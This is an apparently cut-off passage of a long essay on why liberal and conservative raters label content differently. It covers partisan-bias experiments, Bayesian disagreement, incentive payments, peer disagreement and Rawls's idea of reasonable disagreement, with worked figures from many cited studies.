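Van Leeuwen and colleagues propose a different common cause, a person's preferences about how people should cooperate. Someone who expects to benefit from clear lines of command, for example, might both value deference and vote for parties that support it. They used a separate questionnaire and found that valuing deference was consistently associated with conservatism in samples from the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands. Most of their other predictions failed, largely because the political measures were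 poor, so the evidence for their account is still limited.

The causal order is also uncertain in the vulnerability account. Voters who already favor strict border controls have a motive to see immigrants as tough, while opponents have a motive to see them as fragile. The experiment with the executive shows that vulnerability can influence moral judgment, but it doesn't rule out the reverse.

### What a rater study would have to measure

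A study could distinguish between these accounts by using items on which their predictions differ. Most items researchers have used so far, such as attacks on immigrants or the police, don't distinguish between them. The table shows which side should give higher offensiveness ratings under each account.

| Item | Moral foundations | Assumptions of vulnerability | Political group conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
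| Cruel joke about immigrants | Liberals | Liberals | Liberals |
| Insult to a police officer | Conservatives | Conservatives | Conservatives |
| Swearing about the weather | Conservatives | Neither | Neither |
| Cruel joke about a chief executive | Liberals, slightly | Conservatives | Whichever side likes the executive |
| Disrespect toward a union leader | Conservatives | Whichever side sees the leader as vulnerable | Liberals |

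Swearing about the weather offers the simplest test between moral foundations theory and dyadic morality. Conservatives' stronger reaction to swearing already slightly favors moral foundations theory, because it's hard to find a victim. A defender of dyadic morality could suggest that conservatives are thinking of children who might read the comment. Researchers could check this by telling some raters that the comment appeared in an adults-only forum. If the political gap stayed the same, harm to children would be a poor explanation.

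The cruel joke about an executive is a useful test because the theories differ on whom liberals' concern for others covers. If liberals put more weight on care in general, they should object to cruelty toward anybody. If they reserve their concern for people they see as vulnerable, they should object less than conservatives do to a joke about a rich person. In an experiment by Solomon and colleagues, Democrats removed more posts than Republicans did even when the target was white people, which suggests a general concern about cruelty. But the experiment measured removal judgments, which also depend on views about free speech.

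Every rater in such a study would need to report party, social ideology, and economic ideology separately, and complete a moral foundations questionnaire whose wording doesn't favor either side's groups. Raters should also rate how vulnerable each target is to harm, using questions that avoid the words "mistreatment" and "victimization." They should do this some weeks before or after labeling, so that they don't adjust one set of answers to match the other. Separate questions about offensiveness and harm would show whether vulnerability matters mainly for harm ratings, as one might expect, while purity and authority matter mainly for offensiveness ratings.

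The researchers could then enter foundations and vulnerability into the same regression and see how much each reduces the coefficient for ideology. For a fair comparison, the two measures should be equally specific. They could compare general foundation scores with general beliefs about vulnerability, or a rater's view of how much respect the police deserve with the same rater's view of how easily the police are harmed.

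Establishing the causal order would take two further steps. The researchers could randomly add a line to some items, such as a note that the officer in a post had recently received death threats, and see whether it changes the labels. They could also question the same raters again after a year or more, ideally across an election, to see whether changes in ideology come before or after changes in moral values and beliefs about vulnerability.

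## Partisan bias: what it would mean and how to detect it

A rater shows partisan bias when they apply a different standard to an item solely because of which political side it helps or hurts. For example, a Democrat shows partisan bias if they dismiss a joke about a Republican senator's weight but mark the same joke about a Democratic senator as offensive. Two raters who each treat both sides alike can still label a comment differently because they have different moral values or different beliefs about who is easily harmed.

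Suppose raters score how nasty a comment is from 0 to 100 and mark it as offensive once the score reaches a threshold. Ann's threshold is 40 and Bob's is 60, whichever party the comment attacks. They disagree about every comment that scores 50, but neither is biased. Carol, a Democrat, uses 40 for attacks on Democrats and 60 for attacks on Republicans, while Dan, a Republican, does the reverse. Both are biased, but if attacks on the two parties are equally common and equally nasty in the dataset, they will mark the same number of comments as offensive. So comparing how many comments raters mark as offensive can't show whether they are biased.

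A rater can be wrong without being biased. Someone who believes that 0.006% of people die of COVID because a trusted news site printed the figure is wrong, but may judge claims from both parties by the same standard. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto et al. (2019) distinguish the "accuracy" of a judgment's outcome from the "rationality" of the process behind it. A biased process can also produce correct labels, as some of the partisan fact-checking on X did.

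Psychologists usually reserve the term "partisan bias" for favoritism that people don't notice in themselves, as Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) do in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*. But a rater who knowingly marks down the other party's posts distorts a dataset in the same way, so it makes sense to count both deliberate and unnoticed favoritism when evaluating labels.

### From a gap to a charge of bias

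People who call the political gap in labels a bias often rely on an argument like this:

1. Liberals and conservatives label the same items differently.
2. A rater's ideology is irrelevant to what the label measures.
3. So the difference is a distortion.

The argument that labels are biased because the raters' ideology influenced them resembles what Traldi, in *Political Beliefs*, calls a debunking argument, which starts from what caused a political belief and concludes that people should abandon it. There is good evidence that labels differ by ideology, at least on some topics, but whether ideology is irrelevant depends on the label.

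For misinformation labels, the irrelevance premise is mostly true, because two opposite answers about a checkable fact can't both be right. But the wrong answer could come from poor information, so the argument shows that a rater made an error but not that the rater applied a double standard. The premise is weaker for vague claims, such as the one about the death rate in the COVID comment, because raters may be checking different things.

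Whether a political difference in offensiveness ratings counts as bias depends on the wording of the question. If researchers ask whether a comment is offensive "to you," they are asking for the rater's own reaction, which depends partly on the rater's politics. A conservative who takes offense at flag burning and a liberal who doesn't can both answer correctly. If researchers ask instead how many Americans would take offense, there is a right answer, and a rater's ideology could distort the estimate. Many raters misjudge what offends the other party.

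Removal judgments depend partly on how much weight a person gives to free speech compared with preventing harm, and such priorities are a large part of an ideology. The premise that ideology is irrelevant therefore fails if the question is what a platform's rules should be. It is much more plausible if a moderator has to apply an existing rule, such as a ban on publishing home addresses. A conservative moderator may think the rule is too strict, but that doesn't affect whether a post contains an address.

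Even when a rater's ideology is relevant to a label, which party the label benefits may not be. Carol can reasonably have a low threshold for calling something offensive, but that doesn't explain why she raises it when the target is a Republican. To find out whether raters do this, researchers need to vary which party benefits.

### Swapping the party

The usual test is to give people two versions of an item that differ only in their politics. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment rated the quality of invented studies on whether executions deter murder. On average, they rated a study with the same methods as better research when its results supported their view. In a 2003 experiment by Cohen, Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy more when told that their own party in Congress supported it.

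These designs rely on what decision theorists call invariance, the principle that a judgment shouldn't change when only something irrelevant to it has changed. But it is hard to change the party without also changing something relevant. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that these designs often fail on this point. For someone who trusts Democrats on welfare, the party's endorsement of a welfare policy is evidence that the policy is good as well as a partisan cue.

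Real posts are especially hard to match. If a researcher replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump in the headline about Biden breaking his own mask mandate, the story becomes less plausible because readers know that Trump opposed such mandates. The speaker's party can also change what raters infer about the intent of an offensive remark. A rater who thinks Republicans are more likely to mean a joke about immigrants seriously could label the same joke differently depending on who tells it, while still holding both parties to the same standard.

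Tasks in which people apply a rule leave less room for such explanations. Ditto et al. give three examples:

- judging whether an unclear mark on a ballot is a valid vote, when it favors one candidate or the other
- judging how wrong a dirty campaign trick is, when either party uses it
- judging whether protesters in a video meet the legal definition of intimidation, when they support a cause the viewer likes or dislikes

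The ballot task is the cleanest test of the three, because whom a vote favors has no bearing on whether the mark is clear enough. It also produced almost no bias. In Ditto and colleagues' table of results, the correlation between political fit and judgment was 0.04 for the ballots, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 100 students. It was 0.19 for the campaign tricks and 0.37 for the protest video. The video task is the most similar to content moderation, where raters often decide whether something fits a written definition, so its result is a reason to expect some bias in moderation.

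### When honest raters stay apart

Different starting beliefs can produce disagreement that looks like bias. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can be written with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were false than if it were true. Suppose one rater starts 80% sure that a politician's claim is false and another starts 20% sure. Both then read the same fact-check, which says the claim is false, and both give it a likelihood ratio of 3.

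- The rater who starts at 80% has odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 12, which is a probability of 12/13, or about 0.92.
- The rater who starts at 20% has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43.

Both raters have changed their beliefs in the right direction and by the right amount. But if each marks a claim as false when they are more than 50% sure it is false, they will still label it differently, and the second rater will seem to have ignored the fact-check.

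More evidence brings them together, though slowly. If they read further fact-checks, each independent of the others and equally strong, their beliefs that the claim is false change like this:

| Fact-checks read | Rater who starts at 80% | Rater who starts at 20% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 1 | 92% | 43% | 49 |
| 2 | 97% | 69% | 28 |
| 3 | 99% | 87% | 12 |

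Ditto et al. reply that under Bayes' theorem, old beliefs can affect a person's conclusion, but the person can't judge the strength of the evidence by whether it agrees with those beliefs. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research program on how group values shape beliefs about facts, describes confirmation bias this way. If the second rater gave every unwelcome fact-check a likelihood ratio of 1, that rater would stay at 20% no matter how many they read. For this reason, Ditto et al. had included only experiments that measured how people judged the new information itself, and left out those that measured only a general attitude afterward.

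This answers only part of the objection, because people who don't know how reliable a source is can reasonably learn about its reliability from what it reports. Suppose both raters think a fact-checker is equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right half the time. After it calls the claim false, the rater who started at 80% should put the chance that it is careful at 60%. The rater who started at 20% should put it at 34%. They now rate the same fact-checker differently, although neither has a double standard. Ditto et al. accept that people who know little about a subject can sensibly use their prior beliefs to judge new information, but find this explanation far-fetched for tasks like the ballots.

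People can also rate evidence poorly and still be influenced by it. *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, describes an experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They rated the research more negatively than other participants did, but they still became much more inclined to think they might get the disease.

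*Bayesian or biased?* compares people's final beliefs with what Bayes' theorem recommends, which avoids relying on ratings of evidence. In one of its two studies, 501 Americans judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each statement they saw "TRUE" or "FALSE," knowing that this signal was right two-thirds of the time, and later they judged the statements again. A person who was 60% sure of a statement and then saw "TRUE" should have ended up 75% sure. A politically biased person would change their estimate too much after a welcome signal or too little after an unwelcome one. More analytical thinkers ended up closer to the recommended answers, and there was little evidence that they were more politically biased. This method is hard to apply to fact-checks and news articles because their error rates aren't known.

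Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for partisan bias using more realistic information. They told participants about real ballot propositions and varied whether participants learned who had endorsed a proposition before or after reading reasons for or against it. The order in which facts arrive shouldn't affect an ideal reasoner's final belief. If loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, however, an endorsement from their own party should have had more influence when it came first. It didn't, even though such endorsements affected voting intentions more than twice as much as a favorable reason did.

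In a further experiment, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely than those arguing against it to say they would vote for it. When they learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Having a side to argue seems to have distorted how they read the information, even though nobody mentioned a party. Raters who only evaluate comments may therefore be less prone to this distortion than people who write fact-checks to win a dispute on X.

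A dataset team could run the order test by revealing a commenter's party before or after raters read the comment. But it would miss Carol's kind of bias, because she could read every comment the same way, raise her threshold for attacks on Republicans only afterward, and so give the same label in either order.

These newer designs have made some political scientists doubt that partisan bias is as common as older experiments suggested. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025) argues that past research as a whole does not show the bias to be pervasive or inevitable. *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, a 2024 review by Ditto, Celniker and colleagues, still describes favoritism toward one's own side as robust.

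### Paying for accuracy and asking for evidence

Some partisan survey answers aren't sincere. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president might say that it rose, just to express dislike of the president. Political scientists call this cheerleading. Another Republican might not know whether it rose or fell and choose the answer that makes the president look bad, which researchers call congenial inference. In both cases, the survey overstates how much people's beliefs differ.

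*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) used payments to test whether partisans' survey answers reflect what they believe. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. In two experiments, small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between the parties on questions like these.

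Paying for "don't know" matters because people who are paid only for correct answers have a reason to guess. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 60 cents, a person who is less than 60% sure earns more on average by choosing "don't know."

Researchers still dispute how much of the remaining gap is sincere. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, conclude that partisan differences in survey answers often don't reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that it is hard to say what they do reflect. Matthew Graham reanalyzed 44 studies with 242 questions and attributed about a quarter of survey bias to partisan "cheerleading," according to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. *Expressive Survey Responding*, however, calls the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous." Dolan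 (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports on a study in which the partisan gap in views of the economy after the 2024 election seemed largely sincere.

Paying raters for accurate misinformation labels would show how much of the partisan gap disappears when honesty is rewarded, but not whether the remaining difference in beliefs comes from bias or from different information. Payment also requires an answer key, and raters who distrust fact-checkers may earn more by predicting the fact-checkers' verdict than by reporting their own. There is no answer key for whether a comment offends someone. Unless the team also pays for accuracy when collecting the labels it trains on, the classifier will learn from insincere partisan answers too.

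Requiring raters to look for evidence addresses ignorance rather than insincerity. In Resnick's experiment, this requirement roughly halved the gap on one collection of articles. The other half cannot be assumed to be bias, because the two honest raters in the worked example were still 49 points apart after reading the same fact-check. A gap that stays the same as strong evidence accumulates would be a better sign of bias, provided that everyone sees the same evidence, since raters who search for themselves may find different things.

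### Are both sides equally biased?

Ditto and colleagues combined 51 US experiments with 18,815 participants to find out whether conservatives are more biased than liberals, as an old line of research on conservative rigidity would suggest. Each correlation below measures how much more favorably people judged matched information when it suited their politics:

| | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
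|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.245 | 0.208 to 0.280 |
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 |
| Difference, calculated within each study | 0.009 | −0.020 to 0.038 |

A correlation of 0.245 is modest but not trivial. If people saw equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome items and approved of half of them overall, this correlation would mean they approved of about 62% of the welcome items and 38% of the unwelcome ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, since the average was 0.266 in published studies and only 0.139 in unpublished ones.

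The near-equality is an average over studies with widely varying results. In an experiment on health care policy, the correlation was 0.45 for Republicans and 0.11 for Democrats. In another, on gun control research, it was 0.27 for liberals and −0.25 for conservatives, who preferred the studies that went against their side. Ditto and colleagues tested five possible explanations for this variation, including topic and type of sample, but none was statistically significant.

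Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the meta-analysis's conclusion. They objected that researchers had chosen the topics and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. They also argued that the judgments in these experiments were not irrational, and that it makes no sense to speak of bias without standards of accuracy and consistency. In their view, the evidence that liberals show more intellectual virtues more accurately describes current American politics. Jost and Jost (2023), in *Moral Realism and the Search for Ideological Truth*, added that the meta-analysis never checked whether each side's prior beliefs were equally valid.

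On the choice of topics, Ditto et al. answer that the experiments covered many of the most divisive issues in US politics, and that researchers who weren't comparing the two sides had little reason to favor either result. But covering many topics doesn't make the selection representative, and Ditto et al. doubt that anybody could draw up a representative list. The safest reading is that liberals and conservatives were about equally biased on the topics researchers happened to study.

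Ditto et al. asked 401 online workers about findings like those in the meta-analysis. Whatever their own politics, more than 90% called each finding evidence of bias, and 98% said so of the finding that people rate a study's methods more highly when they like its results. This shows that the experiments match what people ordinarily mean by bias, but not that the judgments are irrational, because most people wouldn't think of the Bayesian explanation.

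The dispute over accuracy is partly about two different questions: which raters hold more accurate beliefs, and which are less biased. The first matters to a team that wants correct misinformation labels. But Sultan's analysis of headline experiments showed that more accurate raters aren't necessarily less biased.

More recent experiments don't settle the matter. Ryan and Aziz (2020), in *Is the Political Right More Credulous?*, tested for differences in how readily Americans endorse false and damaging claims about political opponents, and found no evidence that people on the right were especially prone to it. According to *Partisan or Principled?* (2025), Democrats and Republicans both tend to be more tolerant of violations of democratic norms that help their own party, but not always to the same degree.

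### How much of the gap is bias?

Most Democratic raters marked the COVID comment as offensive and most Republican raters did not. This result alone is equally consistent with partisan bias and with a constant difference in thresholds, like the one between Ann and Bob. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how the same raters react when the comment's political slant changes.

One option is to write a mirror image, a comment that mocks people for playing down the virus and greatly exaggerates its death rate. If Democrats marked only the original and Republicans only the mirror image, that would suggest bias but not prove it, because a rater might consistently object to anything that discourages precautions, and only the original does that. A cleaner test would keep the wording the same but tell some raters that the complaint about "fear-mongering" was aimed at a Fox News report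 and others that it was aimed at CNN. A difference in labels would then be hard to attribute to the false statistic or the general tone.

Results from Appel and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much party promotion contributes to the partisan gap over removing false headlines. When the headlines hurt Democrats, party promotion could account for at most about a quarter of the gap, and only about a tenth after allowing for differences in belief. When the headlines helped Democrats, it narrowed the gap by pulling Democrats toward the Republicans' more lenient position.

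Bias could account for more of the gap in harm reports. That gap was 30 points on headlines that hurt Democrats. Party promotion could explain up to 13 of those points, or about 7 after allowing for belief. It explains none of the 37-point gap over whether removing such headlines is censorship. Favoritism toward posters from one's own party also can't explain the gap in Solomon's hate speech experiment, because the poster's party made no difference there.

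## Reasonable disagreement between raters

Ann and Bob have different thresholds for calling a comment offensive, but neither is biased, because each treats attacks on both parties alike. Either could still misjudge a comment, so their disagreement about it is reasonable only if both are informed and careful and neither has made a mistake.

The political philosopher John Rawls gives the best-known account of reasonable disagreement in *Political Liberalism* (2005), where he calls its causes the burdens of judgment. Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter can weigh them differently. Many concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them in hard cases. How people weigh evidence and values depends on their experiences, which differ widely in a large modern society. Both sides of a question can have real values in their favor, and no institution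 has room for every value.

Rawls used the burdens of judgment to explain why free citizens don't converge on one religion or moral philosophy, but several of the burdens apply just as well to people labeling comments. Raters can accept these burdens and still believe there are right answers. Ann, for example, can think Bob's threshold is too high and still think he chose it carefully. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* discusses Charles Larmore's reading, on which the burdens require only a modest idea of reasonable disagreement and no general skepticism.

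### The burdens of judgment in a rating task

A word such as "hateful" has clear cases and many borderline ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which raters labeled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. For 42.6% of 950 disputed posts in a separate test set, they disagreed only over whether to choose "hate speech" or "offensive." They agreed that these posts were objectionable but differed on their severity, as one would expect if the boundary between the labels is vague. The disagreement was larger on the other 57.4%, which at least one rater considered normal. The figures cover raters in general, so they don't show how much of the disagreement follows political lines.

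*STAR* (2024), a study in which people tried to provoke chatbots into breaking rules, includes some borderline cases. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story counts as "promoting" hate, and about whether a chatbot that accepts a hateful premise has broken the rule. Some blamed the user who had tricked the chatbot. Other disagreements arose because raters understood the instructions differently. Rewriting the instructions can remove many of those, so they aren't the lasting disagreements Rawls had in mind.

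Raters who agree on what "hateful" means still have to weigh a post's features against each other. Suppose a post argues for stricter border controls and uses a cruel nickname for migrants. One rater thinks the nickname is enough to make the post hateful. Another gives more weight to the policy argument, which makes up most of the post. Rating instructions rarely specify how much policy argument offsets a given amount of cruelty, and it is hard to see how they could.

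Life experience affects both how people weigh these features and what they notice. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), raters from different countries gave different labels to 692 of 1,580 posts. The most common reason the researchers found was sarcasm, followed by personal bias, swearing and missing information. Only some of these reasons fit Rawls's account. People who grew up with different habits of swearing can find the same word mild or vicious without being wrong. But a person who reads a sarcastic attack on racism as sincere racism has misread it, and "personal bias" could cover both an honest difference of outlook and prejudice.

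People in the same group also have different experiences. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed, starts from the hypothesis that agreement about posts containing these slurs is low even within a community. A gay man who heard a slur from school bullies may react to it differently from a younger man who has only heard it from friends, so asking the people affected may not produce a single answer.

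### When an equally good judge disagrees

Suppose Ann now finds out how Bob labeled the comment. Whether she should reconsider depends partly on how good a judge she takes him to be. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if each is about as likely as the other to get it right. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole, 2023) describes Thomas Kelly's condition that peers know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well, and Jennifer Lackey's further condition that they be equally competent at assessing them.

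In an example Toole adapts from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill and each work out the share per person in their head. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, and nothing suggests that either is more likely to be right this time. Christensen thinks each should take the other's answer as seriously as their own.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this equal weight view by asking what would follow if it were false. Suppose two people start out as peers at judging horse races, disagree about who won 100 races, and never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time, that person could conclude that they had been right about 70 times and were the better judge. Elga considers it absurd to reach this conclusion without checking any results, and concludes that peers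 should give each other's judgments equal weight.

Under this view, people can still dismiss wild answers. If one friend calculates a share of $28 and the other says $280, the first can stay confident, because anyone would have expected beforehand that an answer that was plainly too large would probably be wrong.

Kelly (2006) asks whether someone can rationally keep a belief that equally capable people reject. Elga takes Kelly's view to be that if the evidence strongly supports a claim and one peer has assessed it correctly, that peer can keep the belief and the other should change theirs. But both think they are the one who assessed it correctly. A dataset team without an answer key can't use this view to decide which rater should change their rating.

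According to *Bias Defended* (2024), an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist the doubts that disagreement raises. Ann, who treats both parties alike, therefore has more reason to stand by her label than a rater whose threshold depends on the target's party.

Applied to politics, the equal weight view seems to require people to give up almost every conviction, since intelligent friends disagree about nearly everything. This would be a version of what Traldi calls skepticism from widespread disagreement. Elga argues that the view doesn't require this, using the example of two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether people have souls, whether doctors may ever leave a dying infant untreated, and how much rights matter in ethics,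 and each thinks the other is wrong about most of them. So even if one of them sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she will expect her friend to be wrong about it. She can admire her friend's intelligence and honesty without counting her as a peer on this question, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward her friend's position.

Liberal and conservative raters often don't see each other as peers, meaning equally good judges of the question at hand. Whether a joke about deportation is hateful depends on how easily immigrants come to harm, how much hostility they already face and how much a joke can add to it. A liberal who thinks a conservative is wrong about all of this won't consider him a peer in judging the joke, and he will think the same of her. They could still be peers on a narrower question, such as whether a post contains a home address, because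 neither has reason to expect the other to misread an address. A liberal should be more troubled when another liberal disagrees with her about the joke than when a conservative does, since the other liberal is more likely to be a peer.

Elga's argument explains why neither rater has to give way, but it doesn't give either of them independent grounds for thinking they are the better judge. The friends with the restaurant bill could compare their past results, whereas the raters judge each other by opinions that are as disputed as the label.

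### The problem of the whole package

In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi argues that it is harder to defend being confident that the other side is wrong about many unconnected issues than about many connected ones. He lists nine issues that divide Americans, including abortion, carbon taxes, immigration, guns, the minimum wage and policing. A view on one doesn't seem to commit anybody to a view on the others, but people's answers cluster. In a survey of 406 online workers that Joshi cites, answers on each issue correlated with self-reported ideology at between 0.48 and 0.58 in absolute value.

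Someone who confidently holds the whole liberal package has to believe that people with the whole conservative package are wrong on all nine issues. Ignorance wouldn't explain that, since a person who answered nine yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong. Something would have to draw conservatives toward false answers on unrelated subjects, and it is hard to think of a realistic way of forming beliefs that would do this. The same goes for a conservative's view of liberals. Joshi finds it more plausible that both packages come from influences that have little to do with the truth, so people who hold either package should be less confident. This argument doesn't apply to people with mixed views.

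Joshi's argument doesn't assume that the two sides are equally able or well informed, so refusing to count opponents as peers doesn't answer it. A rater has more to explain with each subject on which they think the other side is wrong.

The reply Joshi finds most promising uses moral foundations theory. A liberal could argue that concern for loyalty, authority and purity misleads conservatives on many issues at once, and a conservative could argue that liberals miss the moral truths these concerns reveal. Joshi doubts the evidence that liberals and conservatives differ in these underlying concerns, because the theory's questionnaire measures purity partly with an item praising chastity, which social conservatives will naturally endorse.

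Another reply is that the issues are connected. Joshi accepts that religion may well link abortion and same-sex marriage. Concern for the worst-off might link the minimum wage and affirmative action, but a person with that concern could oppose a higher minimum wage because they believe it puts unskilled workers out of work.

Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, argues that belonging to a cluster should make people more confident that they are right about everything. In a large population of people who think for themselves and have a 60% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions, the chance that a given person gets all ten right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That is still more common than any other set of answers (the chance of getting only the first question wrong, for instance, is about 0.4%), so a cluster forms around the fully correct set. Other people copy all the answers of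 an opinion leader, including the mistakes, and form a second cluster. Someone at the center of one of these clusters who can't tell which kind it is has about a 50% chance of being right about everything.

Hedden's model gives partisans less support than this suggests. Hedden accepts that a person's confidence on each question dividing the clusters should fall from 60% to about 50%, unless they have further evidence, such as good arguments about the question itself. The model also assumes that people who think for themselves make mistakes independently. If they rely on the same news sources, they could cluster around a shared error.

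Dellsén, in *Interthematic Polarization*, offers a better defense of the individual partisan. If you think someone has a false belief about climate change, you must think they reasoned badly or had misleading evidence. Either gives you some reason to expect the same problem when they talk about vaccines, especially if they use the same sources for both. So you can reasonably trust them less about vaccines than you trust someone who agrees with you about climate change. If everyone reasons this way, views on unrelated subjects come to cluster even though nobody has been irrational. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) similarly attributes people's trust in their own party to an inference that its members are more likely to be right.

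Raters could reason like this too. Suppose several liberals warn that a harmless-looking phrase is a coded insult to Jews. A conservative who thinks liberals are usually wrong about race has some reason to doubt the warning, and a liberal has some reason to believe it. Both respond sensibly to what they know, even though whether the phrase is used as an insult is a matter of fact. A rater whose labels always match one party's views may therefore be careful, but the labels probably depend heavily on whom that rater trusts. Joshi's challenge doesn't apply to a rater who only reports personal offense, because such a report doesn't depend on the rater being right about anything else.

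### Testing the case for reasonable disagreement

To call the gap between liberal and conservative raters reasonable disagreement, one needs three premises:

1. Informed, careful people can answer the question differently without anyone making a mistake.
2. The raters who disagree are informed and careful.
3. They could hear each other's reasons and still have good grounds for keeping their answers.

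Careful raters can most plausibly disagree without either being mistaken when they are asked whether content should be removed, because that judgment weighs free speech against preventing harm. No measurement shows how much of one is worth how much of the other, and Rawls lists balancing different kinds of values among the "burdens of judgment", his term for the sources of reasonable disagreement. The preference gap over removing false headlines could well be a disagreement of this kind, since it remained among people who agreed that the headlines were false.

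A person can also be sure that a view is wrong and still object to suppressing it. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, makes the related point that enforcing a doctrine can be unreasonable even if the doctrine is true. His example is the claim that there is no salvation outside the church. His argument concerns state power, which people can't easily escape, and he treats voluntary associations differently. The argument therefore applies more directly to a government ordering a platform to delete posts than to a platform writing its own rules.

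Rating harm requires both a prediction and a value judgment. Whether a sneering comment will discourage anyone from getting a vaccine is a factual question, but there is usually little evidence about a single comment, so careful raters can make different predictions. They can also disagree about how likely or serious an effect must be to count as harm.

Raters who report only what offends them don't contradict each other, so there is no disagreement to classify. When they judge what would offend somebody else, as Weerasooriya's raters did, they can be wrong. Some of this disagreement may still be reasonable, because members of a group differ and "offensive to Democrats" doesn't specify how many Democrats. But many of the errors probably come from not knowing the other group well, and a team could correct them by asking members of that group.

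Reasonable disagreement is least plausible over a checkable falsehood. Careful raters with different starting beliefs can disagree while the evidence is incomplete. But if they still disagree about a headline on whether Biden broke his own mask order after both have seen a reliable record of what he did, at least one of them is wrong. Raters can more reasonably disagree about an article that is accurate but misleading.

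It is doubtful that raters who work quickly for low pay are informed and careful, so experts provide a better test. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that even expert annotators disagreed much more about posts that most of them called hateful (an average disagreement score of 0.50) than about the rest (0.13). Part of that gap is probably a statistical artifact. When hate speech is rare and raters sometimes make mistakes, a majority will label some harmless posts hateful by accident, usually in a split vote. Still, expertise didn't make the raters unanimous. It can also change where people draw the line. *IYKYK* cites a study by Waseem in which amateurs labeled more text as hate speech than experts did, though both groups had received training. Neither result shows how much equally trained liberals and conservatives would disagree.

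Raters usually work alone, so we can't tell from their labels whether they would keep their answers after hearing the other side. In *STAR*, an arbitrator weighed the reasons of raters who disagreed and wrote a reasoned verdict. A team could instead show those reasons to the original raters and let them revise their labels. If the gap between political groups shrank, part of it probably came from considerations that one side had overlooked. The remaining gap would be more likely to reflect reasonable disagreement, but not certain to, because raters who don't regard each other as peers may dismiss even good reasons.

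### Who counts as reasonable?

In Sap's research, raters with racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive. Suppose a rater gives a low harm score to a post mocking Black people because he thinks they deserve less respect than others. He may understand the post fully and have thought about it carefully. If "reasonable" meant only informed and careful, his label could count as one side of a reasonable disagreement.

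Rawls's definition is stricter. Reasonable people are willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation as equals, and to keep to those terms if others do. They also accept the consequences of the burdens of judgment, including toleration. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls rejects as unreasonable any doctrine that fails a test of reciprocity, which roughly requires people to propose terms they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. Someone who thinks Black people count for less can't meet that test.

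The word "reasonable" needs some limit. A harm label should take account of what a post does to its targets, and a rater who dismisses that harm because he despises them is ignoring it, not weighing it differently from other people. If his judgment still counted as reasonable, it is hard to see what judgment wouldn't, and calling the political gap reasonable disagreement would mean very little.

Whoever decides which raters are too racist to include gains a lot of power over the labels. Scales of racist beliefs often include political opinions, such as whether discrimination still holds Black Americans back. A team that excluded everyone with a high score could remove many conservatives who hold no contempt for Black people. The remaining raters would agree more, and the team could then claim that reasonable people agree, when it had defined many of those who disagreed as unreasonable.

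Rawls does little to answer this objection. He calls doctrines that put religious truth above democracy politically unreasonable and adds that, within political liberalism, "nothing more need be said." In a review of the book, Sandel (1994) uses slavery to illustrate a related problem. If the standard of reasonableness comes from ideas a society already shares, it is unclear how anyone could have used it against slavery in the 1850s, when American public culture did not treat Black people as equals. A dataset team would have the same problem if it took its standard from whatever most of its raters accept.

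The objection is weaker if the team judges raters' reasons instead of their politics or their labels. Two raters might give the same low harm score to the post asking for a white history month, one because she thinks the writer is ignorant rather than hostile and few readers will take it as an attack, the other because he thinks Black people deserve contempt. Only his score depends on denying Black people equal standing. Her judgment may be wrong, but other people can challenge it with arguments and evidence. The same rule would have to apply to a rater who gives a cruel post about evangelical Christians a low harm score because she thinks they deserve it.

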